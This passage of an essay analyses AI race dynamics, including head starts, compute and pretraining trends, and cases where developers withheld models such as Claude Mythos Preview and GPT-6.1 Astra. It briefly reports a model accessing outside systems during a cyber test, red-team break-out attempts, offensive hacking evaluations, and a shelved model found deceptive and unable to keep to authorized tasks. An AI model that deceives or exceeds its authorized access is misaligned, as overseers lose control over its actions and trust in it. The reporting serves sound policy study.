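A small lasting increase in investment can outweigh the loss of a head start over time. Suppose a push gains one day and also makes the field permanently 0.1% larger. If AGI is five years away and the field grows by 50% a year, the original day shrinks to 0.13 days, but the extra investment brings AGI forward by another 0.78. The total is 0.91 days, so clawback, the share of the original day that is later lost, drops from 0.87 to 0.09. With a lasting increase of 0.2%, AGI would come 1.7 days sooner, making clawback negative. Diminishing returns would make the effect smaller, but a push could still lose the benefit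 of clawback without attracting much money.

AI that does AI research is a second source of momentum. If the speed of research depended only on how good existing AI was, a field that got one day ahead would stay one day ahead even as progress accelerated, so clawback would be zero.

This was a remote concern in 2023 but no longer is. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, although Anthropic redacted the published analysis of bottlenecks.

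Christiano expected AI to do much of the work eventually, but thought this would not change the result of his calculation. Time would be harder to win back, but each later day would also be worth more. If the value of a later day rose from 2 to 4 while clawback fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the net value would still be −1 + 4 × 0.25 = 0. The two effects cancel only if AI helps with safety about as much as it helps with capabilities. If it helps more with capabilities, the net value is negative.

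One commenter on *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position* raised a different objection. The commenter believed that the world already had far more computing power than AGI would need and lacked only the right methods, so discovering them sooner would just make AGI arrive sooner. The commenter could imagine small obstacles that would take months to remove today but only weeks a decade from now, and thought these too minor to justify acceleration.

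### Slower growth in new chips

Recent figures on computing power seem at first to support Christiano. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Christiano had predicted something like this slowdown, because buyers would take what existing factories could make and then have to wait for new ones.

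But growth can slow after a boom without clawback, which means growth falling below the rate it would have had without the boom. Suppose sales would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold every year. One year of sixfold growth makes them 2.4 times as large as they would have been, or almost a year ahead of schedule. If growth then returns to 2.5-fold, the field keeps that entire lead. If growth falls to twofold, the lead disappears in about four years.

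Nobody knows what the rate would have been without ChatGPT and the other launches of that period. Epoch's estimate suggests that the supply of chips couldn't keep growing sixfold a year, but it isn't evidence that the boom used up chips that would otherwise have caused a jump later. Companies' purchases of computing power were still growing 2.5-fold a year, and the rise in capital spending since 2024 paid for some capacity that would otherwise have arrived later, if at all.

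### Faster progress in prediction

Evidence from pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, suggests that progress has not slowed. Developers measure progress at this stage by the model's loss on text it hasn't seen. The loss on each prediction is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next word or word fragment. The average over many predictions is the model's log-perplexity, and lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, which correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40%. Newer models have gone below 0.8, which corresponds to a typical probability above 45%.

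New abilities came with these seemingly tiny differences. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could reason usefully in writing. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics after an upgrade to a model at about 0.76.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. A further fall of 0.06 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

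This should surprise anyone who expected the rush after ChatGPT to exhaust the easy gains by 2026. One explanation, though, involves an overhang. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, with a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, the company applied two years of research improvements to the computing power that had built up in the meantime. gw offers this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to be certain.

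The data fit this account reasonably well. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation.

If gw is right, overhangs are real and can produce the sudden jumps that Christiano feared. But this overhang built up during years when OpenAI was constantly releasing products. Early deployment didn't use it up, and the products' success probably helped pay for the computing power behind it. A developer can exhaust the easy gains in one part of the technology while unused potential builds up in another.

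The loss figures are also a limited measure of progress. They cover one company, and the change in slope is based on models from a period of less than a year. OpenAI tested the models on a small set of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artifact of measurement, though thezvi doubts this. Loss also doesn't measure what happens after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability scale. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

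Broader measures of AI capability were already rising faster well before 2026, while pretraining progress was nearly flat. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of four measures. The acceleration was best explained by reasoning models, which made a single jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The sharp break in OpenAI's loss data is harder to find in these broader measures. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR tentatively explains this gap by suggesting that models differ in how well they use the chance to write longer answers.

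Clawback may only be delayed. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, looks at the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take people. That length was growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of computing power and companies could no longer expand it so cheaply. Even if growth fell back to the old rate, models would remain far ahead of the old trend, as with chips.

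### Was the time used?

Christiano's factor of two assumes that people make good use of the days when powerful AI exists. They have certainly done more since 2022 than before. OpenAI (2025) reports that it published its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for testing and releasing its most advanced models, in December 2023, and that it made voluntary commitments at summits in Bletchley and Seoul. Binding rules followed, and by May 2026 OpenAI (2026) was explaining how it would comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and with a code of practice under the European Union's AI Act.

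In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked Congress in September 2026 to pass mandatory national safety requirements, which the United States still lacked. He warned that AI's capabilities could outpace the institutions responsible for governing them, and said the recent jump in capabilities had led OpenAI to support some California bills it had not endorsed before. This supports Christiano's belief that policy follows capability. It counts somewhat against the idea that years of contact with weaker systems prepare society in advance, since the company with the most experience of releasing them changed its position only after the jump.

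Public understanding has also lagged behind what AI can do. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) observed that daily life had barely changed when computers became able to converse like people, and that most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search. Gradual releases let people adapt to the capabilities they notice, which may be well behind those the systems have.

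Developers learned from real use because the public found ways to misuse chatbots and make them misbehave that a few hundred testers might have missed. But some of the most important lessons of 2026 came from unreleased systems. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that one such model had accessed outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test. OpenAI responded by tightening its controls and pausing its largest planned run of reinforcement learning. By November, it had cut its training systems off from the live internet and was having teams of its strongest models try to break out, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A company can learn this way without releasing a model, but it still has to build a capable one first.

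In September 2026, nearly four years after ChatGPT's release, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that Altman had joined calls for a slowdown and warned that companies did not yet have adequate safeguards to control the most capable systems. This shows that learning had not kept pace with capability, although *Planning for AGI and beyond* had said that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress must rise. It doesn't prove that the early releases were a mistake, because the safeguards might have been worse without them.

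OpenAI's newest position, *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), relies less on gradual release to keep progress safe. It proposes that developers agree on successive capability thresholds and pass each one only after showing they have sufficient safeguards. A shared limit could create its own overhang. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a cap on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning and give them time to find better training methods to use once the cap rose.

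Competition also affects whether a developer can act on what it learns. OpenAI says that its September pause in training came at a "real competitive cost" and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Its 2025 safety rules already allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025).

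## Does holding back slow the field?

OpenAI's September pause shows that restraint can be expensive, but not whether it slows anyone else down. The effect of restraint on rivals is harder to observe than the effect of a launch. Google's staff could watch people using ChatGPT and respond within days. When a developer withholds a system, rivals may not know it exists, and any benefit is a rush that never begins. The best-documented cases involve Anthropic's Claude and Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-6.1 Astra.

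### Claude in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that Anthropic generally didn't publish research that made AI more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress, and that it also tried to be careful about demonstrations. But Anthropic believed that many serious safety problems would appear only in large models, so a cautious developer that fell far behind couldn't study them. It could do this research on a powerful model kept in-house without showing the public what the model could do.

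Anthropic began a limited release of Claude in about January 2023, roughly nine months after training it. In a March essay, it explained that it did so because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Some readers were unconvinced. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the essay, *Anthropic core views on AI safety*, one commenter asked what the release could achieve except to intensify the race. Another pointed out that the release came about two months after the bankruptcy of FTX, Anthropic's biggest funder, and a month before Google invested $300 million.

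*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 report from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, praised the delay as a costly signal, meaning a statement or action whose sender would be harmed by failing to follow through. By holding Claude back until another company had released something similar, Anthropic gave up revenue it couldn't recover, which made its concern for safety more believable. The report contrasted this with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to have set off. Helen Toner, one of the report's authors, was on OpenAI's board at the time.

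CSET hoped that signals like Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude would encourage norms of responsible release. It didn't show that the delay had slowed anyone down, and news of Claude reached OpenAI anyway, through the rumor that hurried the launch of ChatGPT. One LessWrong commenter had suspected something similar long before Reuters reported it, but gave the theory only about a 30% chance of being true. Another replied that a model speeds up AI least if it is kept completely secret, more if competitors find out about it, and most if it is demonstrated publicly or released. By that ranking, Anthropic sped up AI more than if it had never built Claude, but less than if it had released the model right away.

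Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude may have gained some time. If Anthropic had released it in August 2022 and caused as much excitement as ChatGPT did, the rush would have begun four months earlier. By the reasoning applied above to the fifteen weeks between ChatGPT and GPT-4, this would have brought AGI forward by between about a week and four months. But the release might have changed very little, since a chatbot from a little-known start-up could have attracted as little attention as Meta's BlenderBot.

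Anthropic seems to have continued holding back for a while after it released Claude. After talking with Amodei in October 2022, Gwern had the impression that Anthropic would build the most advanced models for research but release only second-best ones. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, had the same impression. Some employees later said this had been a priority at the time but never a commitment. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as an advance on the best models available. There is no sign that any rival held back in the meantime because Anthropic did.

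### GPT-4 and the forecasters

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. The *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's document about the model's risks, defines "acceleration risk" as the danger that racing will lower safety standards, spread bad norms and shorten timelines. OpenAI cited this risk as one reason it spent six months on safety research and testing before the launch.

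The company also recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions and asked them how changes to the launch's timing, its publicity and the way OpenAI sold the model would affect concrete indicators of acceleration. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, as would publicizing GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI added that recent launches had shown the limits of quiet publicity, particularly when an ability is new and easy for people to try. This presumably referred to ChatGPT, which it had released as a low-key "research preview".

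A separate analysis found that GPT-4 would most likely affect other countries by increasing demand there for competing products. It also listed conditions that can speed up AI, including government innovation policies and existing export controls.

OpenAI didn't wait another six months, and the system card doesn't explain why. The launch wasn't quiet either, since OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored in about the top 10% on a simulated bar exam. However, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) leaves out the model's size, hardware, computing power and training method, citing both competition and safety. This kind of secrecy may slow rivals, but it also protects the developer's lead, so it isn't much of a sacrifice.

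The seven months between GPT-4's training and launch are also hard to count as restraint. OpenAI needed much of that time to test the model and train it to refuse harmful requests, and it didn't say how much longer it waited because of acceleration risk. It also didn't publish the size of the effects the forecasters predicted, so nobody can compare the predictions with what followed. Waiting until September 2023 would have postponed AutoGPT and BabyAGI, which ran on GPT-4. But ChatGPT was already public and Google was in its code red, so the delay would have come too late to prevent the first rush.

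### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it didn't intend to release. According to *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, Anthropic considered the model so good at hacking that a broad release would be irresponsible. It instead gave selected technology companies access through a program called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could get ahead before attackers had anything comparable.

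The head start was short. By 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about as good at hacking as Mythos. Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that GPT-5.5 was generally available, and linked to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more help from its user. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that the defenders' lead was disappearing faster than expected.

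Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the scores on expert-level tasks in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI also simulated two complete attacks and estimated that the first would take a person about 20 hours. It later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which did better than GPT-5.5.

| Test | Mythos Preview, original version | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview, newer version |
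|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level hacking tasks | 68.6% | 71.4% | – |
| 32-step attack on a company network | 3 of 10 attempts | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Attack on an industrial control system | none | none | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts per model are too few to rank models of similar ability. Two equally good models, each succeeding a little under half the time, would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer Mythos was probably somewhat better, and the main evidence is that it was the first model to complete the industrial attack.

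OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 in response to the announcement, because the model, code-named Spud, dates from around March by gw's account. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the institute's view that hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, withholding a model because it can hack does little to stop rivals from reaching the same ability by making their models better at ordinary work.

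Rivals took longer to match the model's general ability. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with additional safeguards. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) describes it as the most capable model to date on several benchmarks. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* said Fable 5 made GPT-5.5 feel "small and dumb" and considered the cautious roll-out justified, but also reported that people apparently got around the safeguards shortly after the release. Anthropic therefore still led in general ability when it ended the nine-week restriction, and it never stopped improving the model.

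Even a nine-week delay can be costly. Willison (2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who argued in June that developers recover their costs in the few months after a release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. If a rival catches up six months after a model is ready, a nine-week delay uses up about a third of that time. Anthropic lost less than that because the selected companies were already using the model.

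Limited release did spread. CSET's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026) summarizes an April TIME article reporting that leading companies were increasingly restricting access to their most capable models, such as Mythos and GPT-Rosalind. Rivals may have been adopting Anthropic's caution, or several companies may have independently reached abilities that worried them. Either way, companies can restrict who uses a model without slowing work on the next one.

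### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks. Rivals had a chance to respond because this decision, unlike the withholding of Claude, became public almost at once.

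There is no sign that Meta or Anthropic slowed down after OpenAI's decision. Meta introduced its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on 12 October, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Both companies must have done most of the work on these models before they learned of the decision, so the dates show only that neither cancelled its launch. If either company slowed its research, the effect might not appear in its products for months.

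Rivals had little time to change course, because OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November, after a gap in its schedule of at most about seven weeks. The decision also gave them little reason to wait, since a fault in OpenAI's model doesn't mean theirs have it too.

Earlier in September, before OpenAI shelved the model, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that people at the leading companies were asking governments, rivals and others to help them slow down. Three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the country couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

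### The promise to pause

Anthropic once promised, in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, to pause development as well as release if a model was about to reach a dangerous level of ability before the required safeguards were ready. A footnote made an exception, which in the policy's second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones.

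In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise. Anthropic (2026) said that tests hadn't shown clearly whether models had crossed the thresholds, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might not be able to provide the strongest safeguards alone. For example, the research organisation RAND considers it currently impossible to protect a model from theft by the most capable states. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

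The new policy keeps Anthropic's existing safeguards and lists the stronger ones as recommendations for the whole industry. The company also promised to publish reports on its models' risks every three to six months, along with a list of nonbinding safety goals.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company's leaders thought its models could well cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have the required security ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down about as much. The old policy also discouraged honesty, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would have severe consequences for the company.

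Karnofsky expected a pause by Anthropic alone to backfire. Some companies close behind would see it as "an opportunity rather than a warning", and it would probably help them recruit staff and raise money. He also expected officials to think Anthropic deluded. He argued that governments are more likely to listen to a company that proposes a slowdown while it is winning, just as an offer of a draw is most credible from the player who is ahead.

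Several commenters on his post objected. One argued that a developer is no longer the cautious one if it goes as fast as it can to keep up with a reckless rival. Another said people had made career decisions based on the promise. A third thought Karnofsky was treating political will as outside Anthropic's control, when its leaders could help create it by saying publicly that a pause was possible and desirable. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute interpreted the change as a sign to customers that Anthropic was open for business.

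The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, disliked the loss of firm commitments but thought it better to drop them openly than to break them quietly later. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, reached a similar view after an initially negative reaction. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They worried that other companies, many of which had modeled their policies on Anthropic's, would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

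Those other policies are the best evidence that one developer's caution can influence its rivals. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that eventually followed. The frameworks also became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But rivals mostly copied the testing, safeguards and paperwork, which a company can adopt while continuing to build more powerful models. Anthropic never had to carry out the pause, so we don't know whether a rival would have paused too.

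### Too weak or too brief?

These cases are easy to read as proof that restraint fails because rivals continue. How much time a pause gains depends on how far behind they are and how much the labs learn from one another. Suppose the leading lab stops its research for six months:

- If the labs share nothing and the nearest rival is one month behind, the most advanced AI arrives one month later than it would have.
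- If the nearest rival is a year behind, the delay is the full six months.
- If there are three equally productive labs that pool all their discoveries, the field does two-thirds of its usual work and loses two months.

OpenAI was less than a month behind Anthropic in hacking ability when Anthropic withheld Mythos. A lab with such a small lead can hardly slow the field by itself. If its investors and researchers also moved to rivals, as Karnofsky fears, holding back would gain even less time.

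But the restraint may have been too brief and too private to work. None of the four decisions made the public wait as long as a year, and the developers continued other work in the meantime.

| Model | How long the public waited | What the developer did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | About nine months | Used the model for safety research |
| GPT-4 | About seven months | Tested the model and launched ChatGPT |
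| Claude Mythos Preview | Nine weeks, until a model of the same class | Supplied selected companies and improved the model |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | At most seven weeks, until a successor | Prepared GPT-6.2 Astra |

Anthropic explained why it had withheld Claude only after the release had begun, and OpenAI revealed only at launch how long it had been testing GPT-4. Rivals didn't know about these delays at the time, so they couldn't hold back in return. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back only because each can see whether the other does. When one of Gan's three labs slows down and the others partly follow, it keeps to the slower pace throughout the takeoff. No developer has yet tried slowing down so visibly and for so long.

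The months before ChatGPT offer some evidence that AI companies can all hold back for a while without an agreement. Google and Anthropic both had chatbots that they were keeping from the general public, and no company was rushing to match them. But this restraint ended as soon as one company, OpenAI, released a chatbot that people liked.

A long, public pause by a leading company could affect rivals in ways that these short delays didn't. Williams and Freund think a pause by Anthropic would have been credible evidence that it took the risks seriously, and might have prompted others to act together. Karnofsky thinks that in the politics of 2026 it would mostly have encouraged competitors. He accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in future, and has written a private document on when one would be. Rivals and governments can't prepare to join such a pause while the document stays private.
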